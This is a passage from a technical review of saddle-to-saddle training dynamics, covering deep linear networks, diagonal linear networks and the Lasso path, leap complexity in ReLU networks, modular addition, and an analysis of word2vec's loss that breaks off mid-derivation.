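### What is proved and what is conjectured

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, asked which scales of random Gaussian starting weights count as small. This depends on the width w of the hidden layers, because the contributions of many small weights add up. They set the variance of the weights to w^(−γ) and measured the distance from the starting point to the nearest saddle and the nearest global minimum as w grows.

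For γ above 1, the network starts very close to a saddle and far from any minimum. For γ below 1, it starts very close to a minimum and far from every saddle. If it is also very wide, it trains much like a single-layer network, with no plateaus and no preference for low rank. At γ = 1, the distances to the nearest saddle and the nearest minimum are comparable.

Their simulations of four-layer networks are consistent with this. As they increased the width from 10 to 1,000, the plateaus grew longer with the smaller initial weights and disappeared with the larger ones.

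The order of learning also affects which solution the network reaches when many fit the data. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on 20 percent of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one and tested them on the rest. With small initial weights, the test error came close to zero, because the network reached a rank-one solution before learning anything more complex. The network did no better than predicting zero for every entry when its initial weights were large.

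Jacot and colleagues proved only the first step of the sequence. As the initial weights shrink to zero, the path away from the origin approaches that of a network with a single unit in each hidden layer, which leads to a rank-one saddle. For two or three layers, this happens with probability one. For more layers, they proved only that the probability is at least one half, because they could not rule out training getting stuck at the very flat saddle at zero. They expect the true probability to be one.

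Near zero, only the input-output covariance matters, so its strongest mode, if unique, determines the direction of the first escape even when the inputs are not white.

They conjecture that the network goes on to visit one saddle after another, with rising rank, but they name two obstacles to a proof. First, random initial weights almost never point in an unlucky direction, but after the first stage the weights are no longer random, and they might approach the next saddle along a path that does not lead to the expected escape. Second, in networks with more than two layers, the loss curves upwards in some directions around the later saddles, unlike around the one at zero, so the analysis of the first escape does not carry over.

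Proofs of the whole sequence exist for two-layer networks, under stronger assumptions about the initial weights. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, 2019) assumed that these weights already point along the modes. If the initial weights have size e^(−δ) and time is measured in units of δτ, then as δ grows, each mode's learning curve approaches a step at time 1/s. Between steps, the network computes the best linear map of its current rank.

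Gidel and colleagues also proved this for gradient descent with small discrete steps, so the staircase is not an artefact of gradient flow. Their result for gradient flow allows correlated inputs, provided the inputs' principal directions nearly match the modes' input directions.

Martin and colleagues show that, with white inputs and the start described above, the network has learned every mode above a certain strength and none below it, and that this threshold falls in inverse proportion to time. The initial weights don't have to point along the modes, but the first-layer weights must be perpendicular and the second layer must be zero. This start is more structured than the usual independent random weights.

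The conjecture remains open for deeper networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an unsolved problem, and Martin and colleagues say the same of how alignment and growth interact at greater depth. The evidence for deeper networks comes from simulations. In one, Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer network on some entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank three, and the loss showed three plateaus, for ranks zero, one and two.

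### Larger initial weights

Larger random initial weights shorten the plateaus because the weights pass farther from the saddles. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the plateaus are faint at intermediate initialization scales, but the network still learns maps of roughly increasing rank.

A linear network can still learn in steps when it starts with large weights, if those weights have low rank. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks this way, adding a small random disturbance to the weights. Such a network begins far from the saddle at zero, and its loss falls quickly at first. But its hidden units use only a few directions, and gradient flow keeps it close to maps of that low rank. It fits the data as well as such maps allow and arrives at a saddle. The small disturbance then has to grow along the remaining modes, which produces the usual sequence of plateaus and drops.

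If the initial rank is already as high as the data require, the loss drops rapidly without plateaus, and the network still ends up with low-rank weights.

These runs suggest that the initial weights don't have to be small. The steps require a network that starts close to one with fewer effective units than the task needs. Weights near zero meet this requirement because they are close to rank zero, but large independent random weights don't, because they spread over all the available directions.

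### Noise from small batches

SGD's random batches add noise to the gradient, which could in principle push a weak mode away from zero early and change the order in which the network learns the modes.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, tested this with a six-layer network learning a matrix with five modes. Under SGD, the loss still had plateaus, and the network learned all five modes in descending order of strength, as under ordinary gradient descent, but each mode took longer to learn.

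Their analysis helps to explain why the order persisted. Assuming again that the layers share the same modes, with equal strength in each, they derived the amount of noise along each mode during training. A mode still near zero receives very little noise, because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the tiny weights of the others. The noise peaks before the mode reaches its full strength, and the peaks they observed in a four-layer network matched the prediction. If the labels are exact, the noise vanishes once the network has learned the mode, because there is no error left. With random errors in the labels, some noise remains to the end, and each mode keeps fluctuating around its final value.

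## A regression in which the strongest correlation misleads

Researchers have worked out the whole order of learning in one very simple model, the diagonal linear network, for inputs whose correlations do not align with the modes.

This regression model predicts a single output as ŷ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Each input therefore has its own hidden unit, so the network can learn to use its inputs one at a time even though it has only one output. The number of effective units is the number of nonzero coefficients.

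### A running total for each input

Let rᵢ be the residual covariance of input i, the average of xᵢ(y − ŷ). If the loss is half the mean squared error, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = vᵢrᵢ  and  dvᵢ/dt = uᵢrᵢ.

Adding the equations shows that uᵢ + vᵢ grows at the rate rᵢ, and subtracting them shows that uᵢ − vᵢ shrinks at the same rate. Write Rᵢ for the total of rᵢ accumulated since the start of training. If every uᵢ starts at √2 α and every vᵢ at zero, then

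βᵢ = (α²/2)(e^(2Rᵢ) − e^(−2Rᵢ)).

The coefficient depends on the data only through this running total, Rᵢ. For a tiny α, the coefficient stays close to zero until Rᵢ nears ln(1/α) or −ln(1/α), then grows quickly. Dividing both time and the totals by ln(1/α) puts the thresholds at +1 and −1 for any starting scale α.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proved that as α shrinks to zero, training becomes a series of instant jumps between saddles. The following procedure gives every saddle and every jump time.

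1. Set all coefficients and all totals to zero.
2. Calculate the residual covariance of each input, and let each total change at that rate.
3. Stop when another total reaches +1 or −1.
4. Refit the regression by least squares. An input whose total lies strictly between −1 and +1 gets no weight. An input at +1 may have only a positive or zero coefficient, and an input at −1 only a negative or zero one.
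5. Go back to step 2 with the new residual covariances, and finish when all of them are zero.

Pesme and Flammarion's contribution was to prove that gradient flow follows this procedure. After submitting their work, they learned that the procedure already existed in signal processing, where its inventors had designed it for a different purpose.

### Three inputs

Let y = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and have variance 1. A third input, x₃, is a noisy copy of their sum, scaled to variance 1, and has covariance 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57 with each of them. It adds no information about y to what x₁ and x₂ provide. Because y = x₁ + x₂, the covariance of x₃ with y is the sum of its covariances with x₁ and x₂, or about 1.13, while x₁ and x₂ each have covariance 1 with y.

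| Rescaled time | Coefficients of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Residual covariances | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.88 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1.13 | 2 |
| 0.88 to 1.21 | 0, 0, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.36, 0 | 0.72 |
| after 1.21 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The total for x₃ reaches the threshold of 1 at time 1/1.13 = 0.88. The other two totals are only 0.88 at that time, so x₁ and x₂ must still have zero weight, and the best fit with x₃ alone has a coefficient of 1.13. This fit reduces the residual covariances of x₁ and x₂ from 1 to 1 − 0.57 × 1.13 = 0.36, so their totals need another 0.12/0.36 = 0.32 units of time to reach the threshold.

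At 1.21 all three totals equal 1, so the refit can use any nonnegative coefficients. The best choice is the exact rule, with coefficients of 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 0 for x₃, so the network ends up not using x₃, the input it learned first.

The order would be different if x₃ had a covariance below 0.5 with each of x₁ and x₂, because its covariance with y would then be below 1. The network would learn x₁ and x₂ together at time 1, the error would fall to zero, and x₃ would never get any weight.

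### Why no fixed ranking works

The initial covariances correctly predict the first step. In this example they also happen to predict the right order, but they predict that x₁ and x₂ switch on at time 1 instead of 1.21, and they don't predict that x₃ will be dropped.

Adding a fourth input can also disrupt the order. Let x₄ be independent of the others, with variance 1, and let y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.9x₄. The covariance of x₄ with y is 0.9, the lowest of the four. But no other input explains any of x₄'s contribution, so its total rises steadily and reaches 1 at time 1.11, before the totals of x₁ and x₂. The network therefore learns x₃ first, then x₄, and then x₁ and x₂, even though x₁ and x₂ have stronger initial covariances than x₄.

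The next input to switch on isn't always the one with the largest residual covariance, either. If the coefficient of x₄ is reduced to 0.5, x₄ has a residual covariance of 0.5 after the first jump, while x₁ and x₂ have only 0.36. Yet x₁ and x₂ switch on first, at time 1.21, because their totals were already higher at the jump. The total for x₄ does not reach 1 until time 2. Pesme and Flammarion likewise dispute the common belief that training in these networks always leaves a saddle in the direction in which the loss curves down most steeply. That rule would reproduce orthogonal matching pursuit, a different regression method that doesn't always reach the same final solution.

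Pesme and Flammarion proved that when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients are few and clearly different in size, the coefficients switch on from largest to smallest, each at a time of about 1/|βᵢ|, and none switches off. This is the 1/s law of the earlier cases. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, notes that with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the input that reduces the loss most comes first. In his simulation with four correlated inputs, the one the network took up last reduced the loss most.

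Fully connected linear networks seem to follow a similar rule, with modes in place of single inputs. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, conjecture that a two-layer network started near zero fits the data as well as its current rank allows, then learns the strongest mode of the residual covariance. Their formula for when each mode is learned also accounts for how much the modes not yet learned have already grown. It matched their simulations with correlated Gaussian inputs, including inputs that were not aligned with the modes.

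With correlated inputs, a decomposition of Σʸˣ made before training is therefore reliable only for the first step, and each later step can require a new one. The frequency explanation has the same limit if it relies on counts made before training, because a count of how often x₃ and y occur together includes everything that x₁ and x₂ will later explain better.

### The path of the Lasso

The procedure resembles the Lasso, a regression method that adds a penalty λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …) to the loss. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The Lasso path is the series of solutions as λ falls from a large value to zero.

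Least angle regression (LARS) traces this path efficiently. As *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes, LARS starts with the input most correlated with the output and gradually raises its coefficient until a second input is equally correlated with the residual. It then adjusts both coefficients together until a third input is equally correlated too. To follow the Lasso exactly, LARS must also remove an input from the active set when its coefficient hits zero, as *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) states.

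The residual covariances connect the Lasso to the network. At each point on the Lasso path, every input in use has a residual covariance of size λ, and no input has a larger one. In the network at rescaled time T, every input in use has an accumulated residual covariance of size 1, so its average since the start has size 1/T. This suggests comparing the Lasso solution at λ = 1/T with the network's coefficients averaged over training, rather than with its current coefficients. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proved that the averaged coefficients solve the Lasso at this λ as α goes to zero, provided that no Lasso coefficient divided by λ reverses direction as λ falls.

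The three-input example meets this condition. By T = 2 the network has already settled on 1, 1 and 0. Its averages since the start are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.18, which exactly match the Lasso solution for λ = 0.5. Berthier found that the condition held in 76 percent of 1,000 random regressions with four inputs and three data points. When the condition fails, his theorem guarantees only an approximate match.

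Along the Lasso path, the coefficient of x₃ never exceeds 0.30, but it then stays above zero as the penalty shrinks and vanishes only at λ = 0. The network gives x₃ a coefficient of 1.13 and then drops it. The irrepresentable condition, which *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) sets out, tests whether the Lasso will keep a useless input like x₃. Here it requires the covariances of x₃ with x₁ and x₂ to add up to less than 1, but they add up to 1.13. Since y is the sum of x₁ and x₂, this is also the covariance of x₃ with y, so x₃ misleads both methods under the same condition.

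### When coefficients switch off

A coefficient cannot change sign during a jump. Gradient flow keeps uᵢ² − vᵢ² at its tiny initial value, so both weights must become tiny as the coefficient passes from positive to negative. The coefficient then stays near zero until its total has fallen from +1 to −1, when it can grow again.

Pesme and Flammarion show this with two correlated inputs whose correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. The first coefficient initially rises to 0.2 because its input is a partial proxy for the second. When the second coefficient becomes nonzero, the first falls to zero and the second reaches 1.6. Both coefficients reach their correct values only after another long plateau.

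The number of inputs in use goes from one to one to two. In other examples by Pesme and Flammarion, it falls when several coefficients return to zero at once. The number of effective units therefore does not always increase from one step to the next in this model, although each new saddle has a lower loss than the last. If many solutions fit the data perfectly, the network ends at the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

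### What the theorems assume

Pesme and Flammarion's theorem holds for any number of inputs and examples. It requires only that the inputs be in "general position", a technical condition that rules out exact coincidences among them. Data drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one, and the three-input example satisfies it because of the noise in x₃.

Berthier's 2022 theorem is narrower. It assumes that every input has a positive covariance with the output and that no two inputs have a positive covariance with each other. Coefficients can then only grow, so none returns to zero. The second assumption excludes the three-input example, in which x₃ has a positive covariance with both other inputs.

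The stronger assumption in both theorems is that the initial weights tend to zero. In *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025) found that with uncorrelated inputs and a large α, the order disappears here too, because the network at first fits all the coefficients at the same rate.

With a small but realistic α, the order survives, but the stages overlap. In a numerical solution of the three-input example from α = 0.001, the coefficient of x₃ peaks at about 0.78 instead of 1.13, and the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ have already reached about 0.3 each by then. From α = 0.000001, the peak is about 1.0. The last step is also slow, because once x₁ and x₂ have adjusted to x₃'s remaining weight, the residual covariance of x₃ is only −0.36β₃. The push towards zero therefore weakens as the coefficient shrinks, and β₃ decays in proportion to 1/t. Pesme and Flammarion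 used α = 10⁻¹²⁰ for one of their illustrations. They give no rate at which real training approaches the limit, and they report that the agreement quickly worsens after each saddle.

With three or more layers, the order in which inputs switch on also depends on their initial weights. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization*, extended the procedure to coefficients that are products of three or more weights. They describe the time an input takes to switch on as a distance divided by a speed. The speed is the size of the input's residual covariance, as before, and the distance depends on the relative sizes of its initial weights. With two layers and random weights of similar size, these differences stop mattering as α shrinks, because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of the starting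 scale. With three or more layers they remain, so an input with a weaker covariance can switch on first if its initial weights give it a shorter distance.

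## Two-layer networks with nonlinear units

A nonlinear network with a hundred units can spend long stretches of training computing a function that one or two units could compute. Unlike a linear network, it has no modes to learn one after another, because it does not multiply its input by a single matrix.

The most common nonlinear unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one hidden ReLU computes v·max(0, u·x), where u contains the incoming weights and v is the outgoing weight. This function is flat on one side of a boundary and slopes on the other.

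### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Suppose gradient descent has trained a network with one hidden unit until its gradient is zero, although some error remains. We then replace the unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and give one copy 30 percent of the outgoing weight and the other 70 percent. The wider network computes the same function. Its gradient is also zero, because the gradient for each outgoing weight is unchanged and the gradients for the two copies' incoming weights are 30 and 70 percent of the original, which was zero. The narrow network's solution therefore reappears in the wider one, usually as a saddle, because the error can now fall if the two copies' incoming weights become different.

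Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for fully connected and convolutional networks and for attention, where the units are attention heads. In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari described how to embed a narrow network's solution in a wider network by copying a unit, as above, or by adding one whose weights are all zero. Zhang and colleagues add constructions that depend on the type of unit. A copy of a ReLU can have its incoming weights multiplied by any positive number, and an extra linear unit can be any combination of the existing ones. In their simulations, the saddles that training visited involved zero units, rescaled copies or combinations, and never just exact copies.

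The same reasoning gives paths between the saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so gradient flow never separates them. If a unit with zero weights outputs zero, its weights stay at zero. Two ReLUs with proportional weights keep them proportional, and linear units with linearly dependent weights keep them linearly dependent. Each such relation reduces the number of effective units by one. If a small push at a saddle breaks exactly one relation, the network gains one effective unit. Gradient flow then preserves the remaining relations until the gradient is zero again, possibly at the next saddle.

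The number of effective units therefore plays the role that rank plays in linear networks. In a ReLU network, each additional effective unit allows one more kink. When Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with two-dimensional inputs, the incoming weights of all its units lay along a single ray during the middle plateau and along two rays at the end.

### What keeps training near these paths

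Training may not follow such a path, even when one exists. Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that can keep a network close to the path, depending on how a unit's output varies with its incoming weights.

If the output is linear in those weights, all the units turn towards the strongest mode, as in the linear networks described earlier. If it is quadratic, one unit outgrows the others. A simplified equation for this case is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is only about 0.004. With exponential growth at equal rates, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1.

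In networks with quadratic units, unlike in linear networks, adding units shortens the plateaus, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. Making the modes equally strong also shortens the plateaus with quadratic units, but it does not remove the later ones as it does in a linear network. Learning can therefore happen in stages even when all modes are equally strong, because one unit started with a larger value than the others.

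Networks of tanh units need not follow the pattern. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so while the weights are small, each unit's weights turn towards the strongest mode and become nearly proportional to the other units' weights. Linear units or ReLUs with proportional weights act as one unit. But tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z), so once the weights are large enough for the curvature to matter, two tanh units with proportional weights compute something that one cannot, and gradient flow no longer keeps their weights proportional. The wider network still contains the saddles of narrower tanh networks, but no mechanism leads training to them. Zhang and colleagues did, however, observe saddle-to-saddle dynamics with the activation z·tanh(z), which is almost quadratic near zero.

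The tanh network that learned the properties of 32 items could still follow the modes because its task did not require passing through saddles with few effective tanh units.

Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units. For ReLUs, they prove that the saddles and paths exist and show by simulation that training can follow them.

### Covariance with a unit's own output

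We need more than the number of effective units to predict which feature the next unit will learn. In a linear network, the residual covariance determines this feature. *Alternating Gradient Flows* generalises the residual covariance to nonlinear units and uses it in a procedure with two alternating steps.

Kunin and colleagues divide the hidden units (neurons) into dormant ones with tiny weights and active ones that contribute to the output. The utility of a dormant neuron measures how strongly its output covaries with the error that the active neurons leave. It is the average of the product of the two over the data.

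In the first step, each dormant neuron's direction changes so that its utility increases, and its size grows at a rate set by that utility. The dormant neurons do not affect one another, because their outputs are too small to change the error. The plateau ends when the first of them reaches a size of order one and becomes active. In the second step, the active neurons adjust together and the loss drops to a minimum. This changes the error, and therefore the utilities, and the first step begins again. An active neuron can become dormant if the second step brings its weights back near zero.

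For a two-layer linear network, the procedure tracks perpendicular directions in the hidden layer instead of individual neurons. The largest possible utility is half the strength s of the strongest mode of the residual covariance, so the 1/s law holds again. For the diagonal network, Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure has the same limit as the procedure with running totals. It is an open question whether gradient flow follows Kunin and colleagues' procedure in two-layer networks generally.

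In a nonlinear network, the time to activation also depends on the order κ of the utility, which is the number of small weights multiplied together in its first nonzero term. Let ρ be the neuron's initial size and U its utility when its weights are rescaled to length one. If the neuron already points in the best direction, it becomes active after a time of

ln(1/ρ)/(2U) for κ = 2, and (ρ^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ(κ − 2)U) for κ > 2.

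With ρ = 0.001, this is 3.5/U for κ = 2 and 333/U for κ = 3. A feature with κ = 3 would therefore need almost a hundred times the utility to be learned as quickly as one with κ = 2.

### Modular addition

Kunin and colleagues tested the procedure on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With 20 numbers, from 0 to 19, the sum of 15 and 8 is 3. They chose a list of 20 values as a template and encoded the number a by shifting the template a places around a circle. The network received the encodings of two numbers a and b and had to produce the encoding of their sum. They trained it on all 400 pairs, each equally often.

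Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the first encoding and a weighted sum of the second, adds the two and squares the result. It multiplies this number by a list of 20 outgoing weights. Squaring makes addition possible because the square includes the product of the two sums, and the product of two cosine waves contains a wave in a + b.

Any template is a sum of cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the circle, and the Fourier transform gives the size of each wave's coefficient. The template in the experiment had three waves, with one, three and five cycles and coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5.

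Kunin and colleagues proved that a neuron's initial utility is highest when all three of its weight lists are cosine waves with the same number of cycles as the template's largest wave. There are no other local maxima, so a dormant neuron moves towards that wave from almost any starting point if it has time to align. The maximum is proportional to the cube of that wave's coefficient, because the template enters the utility three times, once for each input and once for the output. The three waves in the experiment therefore have utilities in the ratio 64 to 8 to 1.

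After a group of neurons has learned the largest wave, that wave drops out of the utility, which otherwise keeps the same form, and the next largest wave becomes dominant. Learning a wave with coefficient c lowers the loss (half the mean squared error) by c²/20. If the stages are fully separate, the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero.

In the experiment, a network with 18 neurons learned the waves in that order, and the strength of each wave in its output closely followed a numerical run of the procedure from the same initial weights. By the end, the neurons had divided into groups, each specialised in one wave. The theory alone gives only a lower bound on the timing. It assumes that neurons align instantly, but with κ = 3 they are still turning while they grow.

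Frequency in the data cannot explain the order of learning here, since every pair of numbers occurs equally often and every wave is present in every example. The network could be learning the slowly varying waves first because they are simpler, or because they have larger coefficients. The experiment alone does not separate these explanations, because the waves with fewer cycles also had the larger coefficients. The theorem supports the second, since the utility depends on the coefficient and not on the number of cycles. It predicts that the network should learn the five-cycle wave first if that wave has the largest coefficient.

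Most earlier studies of modular addition used a one-hot encoding, in which the template is a single 1 followed by zeros. All its waves have coefficients of the same size, so coefficient size cannot determine which wave the network learns first.

### Products of bits

For the same four inputs, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), let the correct output be the product x₁x₂, which is 1, −1, −1 and 1. Multiplying the output by x₁ gives x₂, and multiplying it by x₂ gives x₁. Both average zero over the four inputs, so the input-output covariance is zero, and the best a linear network can do is output zero for every input.

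Suppose that the rule applies to only a fraction of the examples, spread evenly over the four inputs, and that the correct output is zero in the rest. Raising that fraction does not help, because the covariance between the correct output and each bit is zero even when the rule applies to every example. This depends on the bits being evenly balanced. If x₂ were 1 in 60 percent of cases, independently of x₁, the product would have a covariance of 0.2 with x₁.

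A nonlinear network can learn a target even when the covariance between input and target is zero. A ReLU with incoming weights (1, 1) outputs 2, 0, 0 and 0 for the four inputs, so the average of its output times x₁x₂ is 0.5. Among ReLUs whose incoming weights have length one, the highest such average is 0.35 for the target x₁x₂ and 0.5 for the target x₁. So with only two bits, a ReLU network whose weights start near zero should take 1.4 times as long to learn the product as to learn the single bit.

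The difficulty comes from irrelevant inputs. Suppose there are d bits and only the first two matter. If a unit's random incoming weight vector has length one, each weight is about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 for d = 100. The part of the unit's output that varies with x₁x₂ is proportional to w₁w₂, so the update to each of these two weights is proportional to the other, which starts out small. Adding the term x₁ to the target, so that it becomes x₁ + x₁x₂, makes w₁ grow even while the other weights are small. Once w₁ is large, the update to w₂ is large as well, and the network can learn the product without a long search.

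Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, express this with leap complexity. Any function of ±1 bits is a sum of products of bits. For a given order of the products, the leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds to those before it. The function's leap complexity is the smallest leap over all orders. For x₁ + x₁x₂, each product adds one new bit in the order written, so the leap complexity is 1. For x₁x₂ alone, the only product adds two bits, so it is 2. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the products add 1, 2 and 4 new bits in the order written, and no other order has a smaller leap, so it is 4.

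They conjecture that SGD with a new random example at each step can learn a function that depends on a fixed number of bits in about d steps if the leap is 1, and in about d^(leap−1) steps if it is larger, up to logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Steps, apart from logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 1 | d |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d |
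| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ |

The two targets compared above therefore differ only by a logarithmic factor. With two new bits, each weight grows in proportion to the other, so growth is exponential and the delay is proportional to log d. With three, each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and the delay becomes a power of d. Linear networks with two layers differ from those with three in the same way.

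Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with d = 100 input bits on a sum of four products, containing the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the products in that order, with plateaus in between. The first took roughly d steps, the second and third roughly d³ each, and the last roughly d⁴. The number of steps grew with the number of new bits in each product (1, 4, 4 and 5), so the product of nine bits took about as long as the product of five, despite its higher degree.

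A similar rule applies to Gaussian inputs, except that a repeated variable counts each time it appears. For such inputs, x₁³ − 3x₁ has zero covariance with every input and a leap of 3. When Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network with 500 inputs on this target, training got stuck on a plateau. When they added x₁ to the target, which lowers the leap to 1, the plateau disappeared.

They proved the conjectured scaling only for Gaussian inputs and certain sums of nested products, where each product adds at least two to the count. Their proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other and that projection keeps the weights within bounds. For binary inputs, they had shown in 2022 that two-layer networks learn nearly all functions of leap 1 in about d steps. The conjecture excludes a few functions with special coefficients.

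The covariance rule therefore applies mainly to features that require the network to combine the same number of new inputs. Among these, the stronger tends to come first, as with the modes of a linear network or the waves in modular addition. When the numbers differ, the feature that requires fewer new inputs comes first if d is large enough and the coefficients stay fixed. At a given d, a big difference in strength can reverse this order. A network may well learn a strong product of two bits before a single bit with a tiny coefficient, since their scaling differs only by a logarithmic factor. A product of three new bits would have to be strong enough to make up for a factor of about d.

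The two explanations differ here. How often a pattern occurs affects its strength, but if the pattern is a product of three balanced bits, no single bit predicts it, however often it occurs. The number of inputs that a network has to combine at once is a separate measure of simplicity, and it depends on what the network has already learned.

### Deep networks

Most results for deeper nonlinear networks concern the weights' first escape from zero. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the direction of this escape. With squared error, the weights escape fastest in the direction that maximizes the average product of the network's output and the target, for a fixed total size of the weights. This average product extends the utility of a dormant neuron to a whole network.

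In a deep linear network, every layer has rank one along this direction. Bantzis and colleagues proved that in a deep ReLU network, only the later layers have to be close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values outside the strongest mode is at most of order 1/√ℓ. The ReLUs in those later layers have little effect because nearly all their inputs are positive.

The first layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle and labelled them alternately 1 and −1. As with x₁x₂, the labels have zero covariance with both coordinates. In a three-layer ReLU network, the fastest direction with rank one in every layer has an escape speed of 0.414, but a direction whose first layer has rank two reaches 0.5. In simulations, wider networks found the faster direction more often.

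Ordinary rank is therefore the wrong measure of simplicity here, and Bantzis and colleagues propose the bottleneck rank instead. This is the smallest number of intermediate values that can carry the information a function passes from input to output. They conjecture that it rises in steps during training. When they trained a six-layer network on the MNIST digits, the loss had two plateaus near saddles. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second emerged towards the end of training. This agrees with the conjecture, but their proof covers only the first saddle and does not show that gradient descent always finds the fastest escape direction. The plateaus were also less distinct with four layers than with six, so small initial weights may not be enough to produce clear stages in ReLU networks.

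Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first escape takes for smooth activations such as tanh. They considered networks with a single output, for which the input-output covariance is a vector, and let Γ be its length. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at normal size, the escape time is proportional to 1/Γ for r = 1, to ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and to ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for larger r. These are the same laws as for linear networks, except that only the layers with small initial weights count towards the depth. When they trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the escape times closely matched the predicted dependence on Γ and ε.

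Their second result shows that a feature's strength alone does not determine when the network learns it. They generated targets by adding several nonlinear features, each depending on one direction in the inputs. During the first escape, the network's output grew along a single direction, and its overlaps with all the features grew together in nearly fixed proportions, so the network did not learn the features one after another. Features can also cancel in the covariance. With white inputs, two equally strong features whose directions are 120 degrees apart give a Γ that is √3 times smaller than if they were 60 degrees apart. The escape therefore takes about 1.7 times as long, although neither feature is weaker.

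This agrees with the linear theory, in which a single output allows only one mode. It also means the theory does not predict an order for the separate features of a single-output task at this stage. Rawal and DeWeese do not analyse how the network later learns the nonlinear parts of the features. They also exclude targets with zero covariance, such as x₁x₂ with balanced bits, where any escape depends on higher-order terms and has a different timescale.

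## Word2vec trained on Wikipedia

Word2vec turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that related words get similar lists. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced it in 2013. It is a two-layer linear network whose loss is not a squared error, but Karkada, Simon and colleagues showed that a squared error approximates it closely (*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, 2025). This let them predict, from word counts alone, which topics the embeddings pick up first.

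### Telling real pairs from random ones

The network trains on pairs of words. A positive pair is two words that occur near each other in the text, and a negative pair is two words drawn independently at random. The network takes the inner product x of the two words' embeddings and treats 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as the probability that the pair is positive. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) on a positive pair and ln(1 + eˣ) on a negative one, so training pulls the embeddings in positive pairs together and pushes those in negative pairs apart.

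Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a positive pair consists of words i and j. If words occurred independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that with equally many positive and negative pairs, the loss is lowest when every inner product equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, ln(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)).

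The embeddings would need roughly as many dimensions as there are words to reach that optimum, but in practice they have a few hundred, so they can only approximate the PMI. Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which approximation training finds.

### From the loss to a matrix

For small x, ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) is approximately ln 2 − x/2 + x²/8, and ln(1 + eˣ) is approximately ln 2 + x/2 + x²/8. Karkada and colleagues replaced the loss with this approximation. They call the approximate loss quartic because x is a product of two weights, so x² is a product of four. They also used one set of embeddings for both words of a pair, whereas word2vec uses two.

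Suppose that the loss gives each word pair a weight Ψᵢⱼ, the same for positive and negative examples. Apart from constants, the pair then contributes

Ψᵢⱼ[(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)x²/4 − (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)x].

Completing the square turns this into

(Gᵢⱼ/4)(x − M*ᵢⱼ)² + constant,

where Gᵢⱼ = Ψᵢⱼ(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) and

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

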